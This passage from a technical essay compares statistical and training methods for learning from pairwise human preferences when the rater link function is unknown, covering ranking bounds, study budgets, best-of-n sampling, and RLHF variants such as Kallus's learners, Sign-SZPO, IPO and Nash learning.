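This calculation does not use the link function. A Bradley–Terry fit assigns the higher reward to option a exactly when a has won more often, so knowing that the link is logistic does not reduce the number of answers needed. Many answers are needed because each one provides very little information when the pair is close (about 0.03 bits at M = 0.6).

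### Ranking many items

With a balanced schedule, the link doesn't affect the ranking either, because a Bradley–Terry fit then orders the items by number of wins.

Knowing the link could still help a designer who chooses each pair in light of earlier answers. In their Theorem 2, Heckel and colleagues limit how much. They consider any algorithm that knows the link and gives the right ranking with probability at least 1 − δ on every table of win probabilities that follows it. On average, such an algorithm must use at least

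c · log(1/(2δ)) · Σ 1/gap²

comparisons. The sum runs over all items, and an item's gap is the distance between its win rate and that of the nearest item on the other side of the boundary, for example between the top three and the rest.

The constant c depends on the link and on the lowest win probability allowed in the tables. For the Bradley–Terry model, c is 0.164 if no probability is below 3/8 and 0.07 if none is below 1/4. For the Thurstone model, the corresponding values are 0.169 and 0.079.

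Heckel and colleagues' active algorithm, which counts wins and assumes no link, needs at most a constant times the same sum, times logarithmic factors. Knowing the link can therefore save at most a logarithmic factor. Tables produced by a known link are not limited to easy cases. Heckel and colleagues prove that for any achievable set of win rates, every strictly increasing continuous link has some utilities that produce the same win rates, and so the same sum.

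This result describes how the number of comparisons grows, and its constants are loose. For ten items with δ = 0.1 and c = 0.07, an item whose gap is 0.1 adds 11 comparisons to the lower bound, while the proof for the active algorithm allows it about 370,000. With the narrower margin from the earlier worked example, the algorithm would settle the item after about 550. We can't tell from the theorem whether an algorithm that knew the link would need 500 or 50, so simulations are better evidence about studies of ordinary size.

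Heckel and colleagues simulated the search for the best of ten items. They compared their algorithm with a sorting algorithm that assumes Bradley–Terry and with Beat the Mean, which relies on a form of stochastic transitivity and a limit on how fast win probabilities can grow. Their algorithm needed the fewest comparisons, even though all the simulated answers followed Bradley–Terry, except when the stronger item in the most lopsided pair won almost every time.

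They then took a Bradley–Terry table in which the best item beat the worst 91% of the time and replaced a growing share of its entries with random numbers between 0 and 1. The active algorithm kept finding the item with the highest win rate. The other two algorithms needed far more comparisons and often returned the wrong item, even when few entries had been replaced.

This experiment is weaker evidence against assuming a link than it appears. Random entries break transitivity, so the experiment doesn't test the case where the link is monotone but not logistic. The experiment also defined the right answer by win rate, and only the active algorithm was built to find that answer.

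### When answers are almost noiseless

The lower bound becomes weak when some win probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For Bradley–Terry, the formula for c gives 0.006 if the lowest probability is 1/10, and 0.000008 if it is 1/100. Other algorithms can then use far fewer comparisons than the active algorithm. For example, if the better item always wins, a sorting algorithm can find the best of n items with about n log n comparisons, while the active algorithm needs about n² log n, which is 100 times as many for 100 items.

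I don't think this should count as a drawback of robustness, although Heckel and colleagues present it as a case where parametric assumptions might help. Sorting works because raters rarely err, whatever the shape of the link. A designer can sort the items even if every pair has its own link, provided she has good reason to believe that close pairs are rare and her raters are therefore nearly always right.

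### The saving from adaptive questions

Adaptive scheduling often saves many more comparisons than knowing the link does, and it works whether or not the link is known. To find the top items, a fixed random schedule needs about n log n/gap² comparisons, where gap is the difference in win rate at the boundary between the top items and the rest. An adaptive schedule compares each item only as often as that item's own gap requires. If the win rates are evenly spaced, the total grows as n³ for the fixed schedule and n² for the adaptive one, ignoring logarithms.

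Suppose 100 items have win rates one percentage point apart and the designer wants to find the best one. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the fixed schedule needs 100/0.01², or 1,000,000, comparisons. The adaptive schedule needs 10,000 each for the best item and the runner-up, 2,500 for the third item, 1,111 for the fourth, and so on, for a total of about 26,000. If someone tests an adaptive method that assumes a link against a fixed schedule that doesn't, the result will mostly reflect the difference between the schedules.

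### Estimating win probabilities

A designer who wants the whole table of win probabilities has to estimate many more numbers. Shah and colleagues study the case where raters compare each pair of n items once. If the link is known, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities falls as 1/n. Under strong stochastic transitivity (reading (b)), the best possible method has an error between 1/n and log²(n)/n, up to constants. The rates are this close because items next to each other in the ranking have similar results against the other items, so the fit can pool the raters' answers about them.

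For 100 items, log²(n) is about 21, which is a substantial factor, although the true factor may be smaller. The best possible method is too slow to run, and the error of singular-value thresholding falls only as 1/√n. Shah and colleagues extend these rates to schedules that cover a random share of the pairs. To halve the squared error, a designer who knows the link must compare twice as many pairs, while one who uses singular-value thresholding must compare four times as many.

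In their simulations, the Thurstone model did better than thresholding when the data came from a Thurstone or a Bradley–Terry model. It did badly when the better item won 90% of the time regardless of the opponent, and its error stayed level as the number of items grew, while the error of thresholding kept falling. If a designer uses the wrong link function, more data can eventually stop helping.

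### Sparse designs and unseen pairs

Assuming a link is most useful when raters have never compared some of the pairs. Suppose raters compare two new models, a and b, only with an old baseline, which a beats 80% of the time and b beats 60% of the time. Under the logistic link, a would beat b 72.7% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity implies that a is better than b, but allows the probability that a beats b to be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

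If ten new models each beat the baseline 90% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model, they are equally good. Under strong stochastic transitivity, they could be in any order, and one could beat another 90% of the time, so more comparisons with the baseline can't determine their order.

Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) prove in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* that this problem is general. If a chain of compared pairs connects any two items, unlimited answers determine every win probability when the link is known, but under strong stochastic transitivity many such designs still leave a large part of the table undetermined.

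They also show that randomization can help. Suppose a designer splits 40 outputs into two batches and raters compare only outputs from the same batch. If one batch contains the old model's outputs and the other the new model's, the answers don't show which model is better. If the designer assigns outputs to batches at random, each batch is a fair sample of all 40. An output's share of wins within its batch estimates its win rate in the whole set, so the designer can merge the two rankings.

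With random assignment, the error is at most proportional to the average of 1/√d, where d is the number of opponents each item faces, so raising d from 4 to 16 for every item halves this bound. Randomization does not fix a design in which nearly every item faces a single baseline, because d is then 1 for almost all items.

Data from real contests show the same advantage for a simple model. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on seven datasets of games and one of votes from Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. They then predicted each result from earlier ones using several methods, including Elo and each pair's past win rate. Elo is a running version of the Bradley–Terry fit that raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's after each game. It predicted better than the win rate on five of the six datasets for which they report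 both. In the table, lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693.

| Dataset | Players | Average games per pair | Elo | Past win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tennis | 7,245 | 0.007 | 0.624 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 181 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone decks | 27 | 178 | 0.690 | 0.685 |

Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total error into two parts. One is the misfit that would remain if the analyst had chosen the best ratings with hindsight. The other is the error from estimating the ratings from limited data. For Chatbot Arena, Elo requires estimating 129 ratings, whereas the other method requires estimating 8,256 separate win probabilities. With few games per pair, the estimation error matters more than the misfit.

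The comparison exaggerates what a monotone-robust analyst must give up. Past win rates ignore even transitivity, so they can't be used to predict the result of a against c from the fact that a beats b and b beats c. An isotonic fit would use the order and should fall somewhere between the two methods, but Tang and colleagues didn't test one.

### Estimating weights from features

A designer may instead want to know what people value. In the earlier example, where utility is accuracy plus w times brevity, she would estimate w from N answers about different pairs. The number of comparisons robustness requires now depends on which reading of "monotone" she adopts.

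If each pair may have its own link, she can use Manski's maximum score method, which picks the weight that correctly predicts the most answers. Kallus reports that its error falls only as N^(−1/3). A rough calculation explains the unusual rate:

1. Moving the weight a small distance ε from its true value changes the predicted winner in a share of pairs proportional to ε. These are the pairs that were almost tied.
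2. Raters split almost evenly on those pairs, with win probabilities within about ε of one half. The wrong weight therefore lowers the share of correct predictions by only about ε × ε.
3. Chance changes the share of correct predictions on those pairs by about √(ε/N).
4. The designer can detect the error only if ε² is larger than √(ε/N), which means that ε must be larger than about N^(−1/3).

If all pairs share one unknown link, pairs that aren't close are informative too. The maximum rank correlation method takes two comparisons at a time, one where the first output won and one where the first output lost. It picks the weight that most often gives the first output a larger predicted lead in the comparison where it won. The method's error falls as N^(−1/2), the same rate as with a known link.

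Robustness still increases the number of comparisons needed by a constant factor. Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*, derived a lower limit on the variance of estimators that assume no distribution for the noise. According to Kallus, maximum rank correlation generally doesn't reach this limit. Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, gave a method that does, which estimates the link and the weights together from the data. In their simulations, it was only slightly less precise than an estimator that used the true distribution.

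| Method | Assumption about the link | Error falls as | Answers needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | May differ between pairs | N^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Smoothed maximum score | May differ between pairs, but each link is smooth (twice differentiable) | N^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as many |
| Maximum rank correlation | One unknown link | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Klein–Spady | One unknown link | N^(−1/2), with the lowest possible variance | 4 times as many |
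| Maximum likelihood | Known link | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |

These rates hold for large samples. Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund (2025) note in *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models* that researchers have found the original method very hard to implement and unreliable in small samples, and they propose a version that is easier to compute. A designer with a few hundred answers may do better to fit a logistic model and check whether the weights change much under a different link. The rates also apply only to a fixed list of features. For a flexible policy, the rate depends on how complex the policy can be.

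### A budget for one study

Suppose a developer wants to release the best of eight versions of a chatbot, the true link is logistic, and each version beats the next-best one 55% of the time. The best version then beats the worst 80% of the time. Each comparison uses a new prompt and a different rater. Whitfill and Slocum paid their labelers $15 an hour. At that rate, each comparison costs $1.25 if a rater can compare 12 pairs of long answers in an hour.

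| Question | Comparisons if the link is known | Comparisons if it is not | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the new version better than the current one (55% against 45%)? | 270 | 270 | $340 |
| Which of the eight is best? (balanced schedule) | 2,240 | 2,240 | $2,800 |
| Which of the eight is best? (two stages) | 1,160 | 1,160 | $1,450 |
| How often does each version beat each other one, with a standard error of 2.7 points? | 2,240 | up to 8,960 | up to $11,200 |

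In each of the first three rows, the developer has about a 95% chance of being right. In the balanced schedule, raters compare each of the 28 pairs 80 times. In the two-stage schedule, they compare each pair 20 times, and the developer keeps the three versions with the most wins. Raters then compare each of the three remaining pairs 200 times, and only these new answers decide the winner. Both stages are balanced, so knowing the link would not change either result. Dropping the weaker versions is safe under strong stochastic transitivity, because the best version still has the highest win rate among those that remain.

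The last row is the only one in which robustness requires more answers. Estimating each pair separately from 80 answers gives an average standard error of 5.3 percentage points. A Bradley–Terry fit estimates only seven reward differences for the 28 pairs, so its variance is on average a quarter (7/28) as large. The developer needs four times as many answers to match that variance without any assumption. With n versions, the factor is n/2. An isotonic fit would need fewer answers, which is why the table gives the factor as "up to".

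This advantage disappears if the logistic curve is wrong enough. If its predictions are typically off by 5 percentage points, separate estimates become more accurate after about 67 answers per pair. If they are off by 3 points, it takes about 187 answers per pair, which is close to the average in the Chatbot Arena data.

How close the versions are affects the budget much more than the link does. If each version beats the next 52% of the time instead of 55%, the balanced schedule needs about 12,000 comparisons and costs $15,000. Reusing raters can also raise the cost. If each rater answers 20 questions, and the correlation between two answers from the same rater is 0.05, the variance is 1.95 times as large, so the developer needs almost twice as many comparisons, whether or not she knows the link.

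## Training or selecting a model without a known link

A developer can use collected comparisons to select among a model's outputs or to train the model to produce better ones. Selection needs only the order of the outputs. Most training methods also use the distances between rewards, which normally come from the logistic curve.

Some newer training methods do not assume a particular link. Their developers tested them on simulated raters, programs that turn a known reward into a choice. Simulation lets experimenters vary the link and compare the result with the true reward, but it gives no evidence about which links describe human raters.

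### Selecting the best of n draws

Best-of-n sampling returns whichever of n draws a scoring model ranks highest, so replacing every score s with s³ or e^s does not change the result, even if the replacement differs from prompt to prompt. The method also avoids trade-offs between prompts because it chooses separately for each one.

If the scorer ranks outputs correctly and no two are equally good, the output selected from n candidates beats a fresh draw from the same model with probability n/(n + 1). The candidates and the fresh draw are n + 1 independent draws from that model, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the fresh draw is best with probability 1/(n + 1). With n = 16, the selected output is better 94% of the time.

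The cost of selection, apart from computing time, is that the outputs move away from the reference policy. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output, take the log of its new probability divided by its reference probability, then average over the outputs of the new policy. With natural logs, the unit is the nat. Best-of-n sampling has a simple bound:

1. Describe each output by the share q of reference outputs that are worse. For the reference policy, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
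2. The best of n draws falls below q only if all n draws do, which has probability qⁿ. Its density is therefore n·q^(n−1), compared with 1 for the reference policy.
3. The divergence is the average of log(n·q^(n−1)) over selected outputs. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log q, and that average is −1/n.

The result is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats at n = 16. This is an upper bound when outputs can repeat. For example, with three equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 3, or 1.10 nats.

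Both formulas hold whatever the utilities are. A developer who knows nothing about the link can therefore say how often selection improves an answer, but not by how much. If drawing 16 candidates for every prompt takes too much compute, she can train the model to imitate the selected outputs, which still uses only the order of the candidates.

### Why reward maximization needs more than order

Standard RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for divergence from the reference policy. As Kallus notes, the solution has a simple form. The new probability of output y is proportional to

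π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference policy, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Because the reward is in the exponent, distances between rewards have a large effect.

Suppose a prompt has three equally likely outputs, with rewards of either 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. The outputs rank in the same order in both cases. The table shows how often each method produces the best, middle and worst output.

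| Method | Rewards 0, 1, 2 | Rewards 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three draws | 70%, 26%, 4% | 70%, 26%, 4% |
| Reward maximization, β = 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | over 99.9%, then almost nothing |
| Reward maximization, divergence fixed at 0.27 nats | 67%, 24%, 9% | 69%, 17%, 14% |

In the last row, the developer fixes the divergence and adjusts β to match. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant then has no effect, and the two policies become much more alike. Developers who are unsure of the link should therefore set a divergence budget instead of a fixed penalty.

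A budget shared across many prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the rewards determine how much of it each prompt gets. Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely answers, with a reward gap of 1 on the first prompt and 10 on the second. With a total budget that makes β equal to 5, the better answer's probability rises from 50% to 55% on the first prompt and to 88% on the second. If a wrong link shrinks the larger gap to 3, the same budget gives 65% and 86%, so more of it goes to the first prompt, where getting the better answer matters less. Dividing the budget well requires knowing the ratios of gaps across prompts, which order alone doesn't determine.

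### When the scorer makes mistakes

Real scorers rank some outputs wrongly, and the effect on best-of-n sampling depends on which ones. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are worse than all the others, but the scorer ranks them above everything else, perhaps because they cite impressive sources that don't exist. It ranks the remaining 99% perfectly, so it orders 98% of random pairs correctly.

| Draws (n) | Divergence bound (nats) | Win rate with a perfect scorer | Win rate with the flawed scorer | Chance of selecting a bad output |
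|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 77% | 4% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% | 82% | 10% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 80% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 5.22 | 99.8% | 1% | 99% |

The win rate peaks at about ten draws and then collapses, because a larger search is more likely to find an output that the scorer overrates. Scoring errors do less damage when they are spread evenly over all outputs. If scores and utilities are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the selected output wins about 74% of the time with 16 draws and 87% with 500.

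A scorer's accuracy on random pairs is a poor guide to how it will perform in best-of-n sampling. A better test is to have people compare selected outputs with fresh draws, at several values of n up to the largest the developer plans to use. If the selected outputs win less often as n grows, the scorer is selecting outputs that it scores too highly.

### Reward models that aim only at the right order

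*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proposes order consistency as the goal of reward modeling. A reward model is order-consistent if it ranks any two prompt–answer pairs in the same order as the true reward. The paper assumes that raters are right more often when the difference in true reward is larger, but it doesn't specify a curve for how accuracy rises with that difference.

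Their method replaces the Bradley–Terry fit with an ordinary classifier. The developer splits each comparison into two examples, labeling one answer "won" and the other "lost". The classifier learns to predict the label from a single prompt and answer, and the log odds of its prediction serve as the reward. Since the method never subtracts one reward from another during training, it works with almost any classification software.

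Sun and colleagues support the goal with a theorem, but its conditions are strict. In one version, the reward model must agree with 99.75% of raters' labels, and raters must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. The theorem then guarantees the correct order for only about 75% of pairs. In the paper's experiments, 5% to 38% of the labels were wrong, so no reward model could have agreed with 99.75% of them.

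The argument for counting wins is a better justification. With enough data, the classifier's score rises with an answer's chance of beating a random rival. If the rivals are other answers to the same prompt, drawn in the same way for each answer, then under strong stochastic transitivity (reading (b)) these chances rank the answers in the same order as their utilities. Scores may not be comparable between prompts, since an answer can win often because its rivals are poor, but best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt.

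Sun and colleagues did over 12,000 runs with six language models and two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used existing reward models as the raters and trained small scorers on the resulting labels. They then used each scorer to select the best of 500 outputs, and measured the result with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier.

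These experiments show that a developer can ignore the link without losing much, even when the logistic assumption is true. They don't show that classifiers handle an unknown link better, because the simulated raters followed a logistic curve. The Bradley–Terry model was therefore correct up to scale, and the classifiers' advantage must have come from something else.

Sun and colleagues also got better scorers when raters compared answers to different prompts rather than to the same one. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so their labels are noisy. In an example from the longer version of the paper, Sun and colleagues assume that the quality of answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, and that a rater's chance of labeling a pair correctly is a logistic function of the difference in quality. Raters then label 67% of pairs correctly when the bell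 curve's standard deviation is 1, and 78% when it is 2. Answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality, so raters make fewer mistakes.

The improvement was greatest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. When they were the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, scorers trained on comparisons within prompts often failed to improve the outputs at all, while scorers trained on comparisons across prompts still improved them.

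Comparing answers to different prompts may be much harder for people than for a reward model. A reward model scores every prompt and answer on one scale, but a person may have no clear view on whether a recipe is better than a poem. Her choice may also depend on which prompt was easier to answer, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. A developer should test these comparisons on a small group of raters before building a dataset from them.

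### Training a policy while leaving the link free

Kallus aims for the policy with the highest average utility within a divergence budget. As in DPO, there is no separate reward model. The developer computes an answer's implied reward as the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. When two answers are compared, the first answer's implied lead, t, is its implied reward minus the second answer's.

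For the best policy, this lead equals the true utility gap divided by an unknown constant. The chance that a rater picks the first answer is therefore Ψ(t) for some increasing curve Ψ. DPO sets Ψ to the logistic curve, while Kallus estimates the policy without fixing Ψ in advance. His approach assumes the same link for all prompts (reading (a)) and uses the identification theorem described earlier. He offers three learners.

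**Fitting the link by isotonic regression.** The PSPO learner searches for the policy and the non-decreasing curve that together make the recorded results most probable. For a given policy, finding the curve is easy. Suppose the first answer's implied leads in five comparisons are −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3, and it lost, won, lost, won and won. The second and third results are in the wrong order, so the fit averages them, giving win probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

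Improving the policy is difficult because the curve adapts to any set of leads, so the fit depends only on their order. A small change to the policy doesn't change the fit until two leads swap places, and then the fit can jump. Kallus proves that the learner converges to the right policy with enough data, but doesn't prove how fast.

**Fitting the link by kernel regression.** OSPO estimates Ψ(t) as a weighted average of the results of comparisons whose leads are close to t. It then adjusts the policy to make those results more probable under the estimated curve. The curve is smooth, so small changes to the policy have small effects. Errors in the curve affect the policy only through products of small errors, which reduces their impact.

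The curve can fall instead of rise. If the learner reverses every lead, a falling curve fits the answers equally well, and the policy would then favor the worst outputs. After training, the developer has to check that larger leads go with more wins, and flip the sign of the leads if they don't.

**Ranking pairs of pairs.** RSPO extends the maximum rank correlation method, described earlier, from linear weights to policies. It does not estimate a link. It pairs comparisons that the first answer won with comparisons that it lost, and chooses the policy that most often implies a larger lead for the first answer in the comparison it won.

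This objective also changes in jumps, so in practice Kallus uses a smooth substitute called PoP-DPO. Let sᵢ be the implied lead of the preferred answer over the rejected one in comparison i. DPO minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^(−sᵢ)) over comparisons, while PoP-DPO minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^(−sᵢ−sⱼ)) over pairs of comparisons. PoP-DPO is as easy to run as DPO, but it uses the logistic curve again, and the guarantee for RSPO doesn't cover it.

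The table gives the guaranteed rates for n comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The third column is for a moderately flexible class of policies that Kallus uses as an example.

| Learner | Error for simple policy classes | Error for a more flexible class | Answers needed to halve the error in the flexible class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO | converges, no known rate | converges, no known rate | unknown |
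| OSPO | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| RSPO | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times as many |

These are upper bounds, so RSPO may do better in practice. All the guarantees assume that the class of policies contains the best one. If it doesn't, each learner approaches its own best approximation, and these three approximations may differ.

### How the three learners performed

In Kallus's synthetic experiment, a small neural network learned to choose among ten actions from 1,000 simulated comparisons. The link was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. With s = 0, it was an ordinary logistic curve, and an action with a lead of 0.5 won 88% of the time. With s = 1.5, the simulated raters hardly noticed small differences but rarely missed large ones, so a lead of 0.5 won only 51% of the time, while a lead of 2 won 94%.

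All the methods did well with the logistic link. As s grew, DPO got steadily worse. Small departures from the logistic link had little effect on PoP-DPO, but it also got worse as s grew, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. PSPO changed little with s, though it was less accurate overall. OSPO did best at every value of s. Both PSPO and OSPO began with a short round of DPO, so they also started from the logistic link.

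The other experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with two answers to each of 5,000 prompts. A larger reward model scored the answers, and the same family of links turned the scores into choices. As before, the methods performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO got worse as the link moved away from logistic. But PSPO and OSPO were now noisy and unstable, and PoP-DPO was the most stable of the three. To keep training going, Kallus mixed 5% of the logistic curve into the links that PSPO and OSPO estimated.

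Kallus's experiment is weak evidence about language models. Each run took 100 training steps with four comparisons per step, so at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons directly updated the model. He repeated the experiment four times and evaluated each policy on 64 prompts taken from the training set. He says the results should be read qualitatively.

For a small policy, OSPO has the best guarantee and the best results. PoP-DPO is currently more practical for a language model, but a developer can't treat it as fully robust. She can test her own setup as Kallus did, by simulating answers under several links and checking whether the trained policy changes much.

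Kallus suggests another approach but has not tested it. The developer would train an initial policy, estimate the link once from that policy's implied leads, and then train again with that link held fixed. The second round would be as simple as DPO, with the estimated link in place of the logistic one.

Even if every pair has its own link (reading (c)), a developer can train a policy whose implied leads have the right signs. Kallus considers this valuable but warns that the policy may maximize a different reward that orders the same pairs correctly.

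### Learning from the direction of a change

Qining Zhang and Lei Ying's algorithm, Sign-SZPO, needs even less information. It asks only whether a small change to the policy makes it better or worse. Each update in *Sign-SZPO* has four steps:

1. Add a small random change to all the policy's parameters at once.
2. Run the old and the changed policy D times each, and show a rater the two batches of results. Repeat this N times.
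3. Take a majority vote over the N answers.
4. If the changed policy wins, move the parameters a short distance in the direction of the change. If it loses, move them the opposite way.

A random change to a policy rarely points in the best direction, but part of it points toward either higher or lower average utility. If the vote is right, the algorithm moves in the direction that raises average utility. These gains add up over many updates, and the algorithm doesn't require a measure of how much better one policy was.

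The vote can be wrong even when raters make no mistakes. In an example from the paper, the old policy always earns a reward of 1. The changed policy earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise takes a gamble that yields 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The gamble averages 1, so the changed policy averages 1 + ε and is better.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a rater compares one result from each policy. The changed policy is better on average, but it wins only if it earns 2 or 5, which happens 36% of the time. Adding raters would only make the majority more likely to pick the worse policy. If the rater instead compares the averages of 100 results from each policy, the changed policy wins about 86% of the time. The algorithm therefore needs batches, which work like the bundles of prompts described earlier.

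When a rater compares single results, the changed policy must lead by more than 0.375 to win most comparisons if the rater is noiseless, and by more than 0.277 if the rater follows the standard logistic curve. With a linear link, any lead is enough. Sharper raters therefore reduce the random error in the vote but can increase this systematic error.

The convergence bound reflects both errors. With a suitable size of random change, the average slope of utility at the policy the algorithm returns is at most of the order of

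√d · [√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D],

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of parameters, H is the length of a task, T is the number of updates, and σ′(0) is the steepness of the link at zero. The last term, ε_D, is the lead below which batches of size D may favor the wrong policy, and it shrinks at least as fast as H/√D. Halving either of the last two terms can therefore take 16 times as many votes or batches 16 times as large.

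When the slope is near zero, small changes to the policy no longer help, but a very different policy might still be better. The bound also grows with √d, so the number of updates has to rise in proportion to the number of parameters, d, to keep the bound from growing. That is manageable for the networks of about 6,000 parameters in the main experiments, but the bound guarantees little for a language model with billions.

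Those experiments used two simulated robots to compare Sign-SZPO with several methods, including ZPG, a similar algorithm that uses the logistic curve to convert choice frequencies into reward gaps. The table shows the final policies' average returns (higher is better).

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic raters | HalfCheetah, linear raters | Hopper, logistic raters | Hopper, linear raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
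| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

DPO and the reward model did badly even when the logistic assumption was correct, so the link mostly doesn't explain their low scores. ZPG is a more informative comparison. Changing the raters' link from logistic to linear lowered ZPG's score by 388 points on one robot and 248 on the other, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each. ZPG still learned well because it usually moved in the right direction, even when its estimate of the gap's size was wrong.

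The published version of *Sign-SZPO* describes these experiments as proof of concept. For each of the 1,000 updates, 101 simulated raters judged a single pair of results. Collecting those 101,000 judgments from human raters would cost about $126,000 at the $1.25 per comparison estimated earlier for long chatbot answers. The algorithm also needs new judgments after every update, so a developer can't run it on an existing dataset.

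### Optimizing win probability instead of utility

Some methods avoid the unknown link by taking the probability of winning a comparison, rather than utility, as the goal. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), and Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes both in a common notation.

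IPO scores each output y by its win rate W(y) against a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. It then trains the policy π so that the difference in log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) between any two outputs equals the difference in their win rates divided by β. The resulting probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(W(y)/β), which is the formula for KL-regularized reward maximization with the win rate in place of the reward.

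If raters always prefer A to B, the DPO loss keeps falling no matter how large A's implied lead grows. Sun and colleagues cite Azar and colleagues' warning that this can cause overfitting. IPO's target lead is finite because win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO doesn't push a policy to extremes.

But win rates also compress large gaps in utility. With the three equally likely outputs from before, raters who follow the logistic curve, and β = 1, IPO produces the best output 40% of the time when the utilities are 0, 1 and 2, and 45% of the time when they are 0, 1 and 10. Reward maximization produced it 67% and over 99.9% of the time. A different link would change IPO's percentages even with the same utilities.

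Nash learning has no fixed opponent. It seeks a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and such a policy exists even when preferences form a cycle. For the three raters who ranked the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, that policy produces each option a third of the time.

Without a divergence penalty, the Nash learning solution for one person's preferences is always to produce the best output, provided that output beats every other output more than half the time. This holds even if each pair has its own link. IPO without a penalty picks the output with the highest win rate against its opponent, so it needs strong stochastic transitivity to find the best one. With a penalty, both methods depend on how large the win probabilities are, and therefore on the link.

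Their target can also differ from average utility when a policy's results vary. In the gamble example, the policy that always earns 1 wins 64% of comparisons against the policy that averages 1.2. A method that maximizes win probability will choose the sure 1, which is the correct choice for that target. *Sign-SZPO* criticizes such methods as usually too pessimistic and far from the best policy, although whether this holds depends on how often small wins come with large losses. Nash learning's distortion guarantee, discussed earlier, holds only for a logistic link of known steepness.

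Horwitz and colleagues object that an average win probability can hide serious failures. An answer that some people love and others hate can have the same average as one that everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad results and report better safety with no significant loss in win rate.

This makes a policy more sensitive to where it loses, but not fully sensitive to how badly it loses, because the risk measure is still computed from win probabilities, which hardly change when an already large gap grows.

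### Matching the method to the assumption

| Method | What must hold | What it aims for | Main practical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling with a classifier as scorer | Reading (b), and the same mix of rivals for all answers to a prompt | The best of n outputs for each prompt | Large n finds the scorer's mistakes |
| Kallus's learners | Reading (a), and enough variety in the pairs | Highest average utility within a divergence budget | Unstable on language models, or partly dependent on the logistic curve |
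| Sign-SZPO | One link applied to the average utility of a batch | A policy that small changes can't improve | Needs new answers at every update |
| IPO | Nothing about utility | Highest win rate against a fixed opponent, within a penalty | Ignores how much large gaps matter |
| Nash learning | Nothing about utility | A policy that no rival beats more than half the time | Ignores how much large gaps matter |

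Best-of-n sampling with a modest n is the natural first choice for most developers. Among the methods in the table that aim for higher utility, it requires the weakest assumption about how raters respond. It also works with existing comparisons and is easy to check with new ones. Training for average utility becomes worthwhile when the model has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others. If the developer has also collected willingness-to-pay data, she can train on the stated sums and compare the result with a policy from one of Kallus's learners. The two methods rely on different assumptions, so a large difference between the results would be a reason to collect more data before releasing either model.

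## Testing whether responses are monotone, and what to do when they are not

A monotone response is a weaker assumption than a logistic one, but it can still be false. Readings (a), (b) and (c) each rule out certain patterns of answers, and a designer can look for those patterns before relying on a reading. The table lists five checks, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | Warning sign | What it refutes |
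|---|---|---|
| Repeat a pair | The same rater changes her answer | Noiseless choice |
| Swap the order of presentation | The winner depends on which answer is on the left | All three readings, for data collected in one order |
| Look for cycles | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time | (c), and therefore (a) and (b) |
| Test strong stochastic transitivity | a beats b more than half the time, but b beats c more often than a does | (b), and therefore (a) |
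| Test the quadruple condition | a beats b more often than c beats d, but b beats d more often than a beats c | (a) only |

### Repeats and swaps

A 60% share for A can come from raters who waver or from consistent raters who disagree with each other. We can distinguish these cases by asking each rater the question twice. If every rater picks A with probability 0.6, two answers from the same rater agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 100% if every rater is consistent. The repeat should come long enough after the first question that the rater doesn't just remember her answer.

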